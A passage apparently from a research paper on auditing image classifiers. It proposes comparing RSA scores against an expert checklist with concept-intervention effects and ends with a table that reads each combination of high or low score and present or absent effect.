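None of the vision studies named so far both scores a model against an expert RDM using RSA and intervenes on the same concepts. Rahman and colleagues intervene on concepts from a dermatologist's checklist but don't compare the model's distances with the checklist. The two language-model studies do both, but their reference relations and orders were chosen by the researchers themselves.

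An auditor could fill this gap for one model by estimating each checklist item's weight in the distances, measuring the effect of changing that item, and comparing the two. With only seven items, a correlation between weights and effects would be very uncertain, so comparing them item by item makes more sense. In the table, a score is high if it clearly exceeds the baselines and remains after controlling for known confounds. An effect is present if it goes in the predicted direction and clearly exceeds both the effects of control changes and the responses of null classifiers.

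| RSA score | Intervention effect | What the auditor may conclude | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Present | The concept is prominent in the embeddings, and the output depends on it or on something that changed with it. | Whether the intervention altered other concepts |
| High | Absent | The concept is prominent, but there is no evidence that the model uses it. | Whether the same intervention works on a classifier trained to detect the concept, and whether a backup route exists |
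| Low | Present | The model probably uses the concept although it is faint in the distances, so the low score is no reason to reject the model. | Whether the altered images or embeddings resemble real ones, and whether side effects explain the result |
| Low | Absent | There is no evidence that the model uses the concept, but it may still encode it. | Whether a probe can read the concept, and whether the test images contain enough examples of it |
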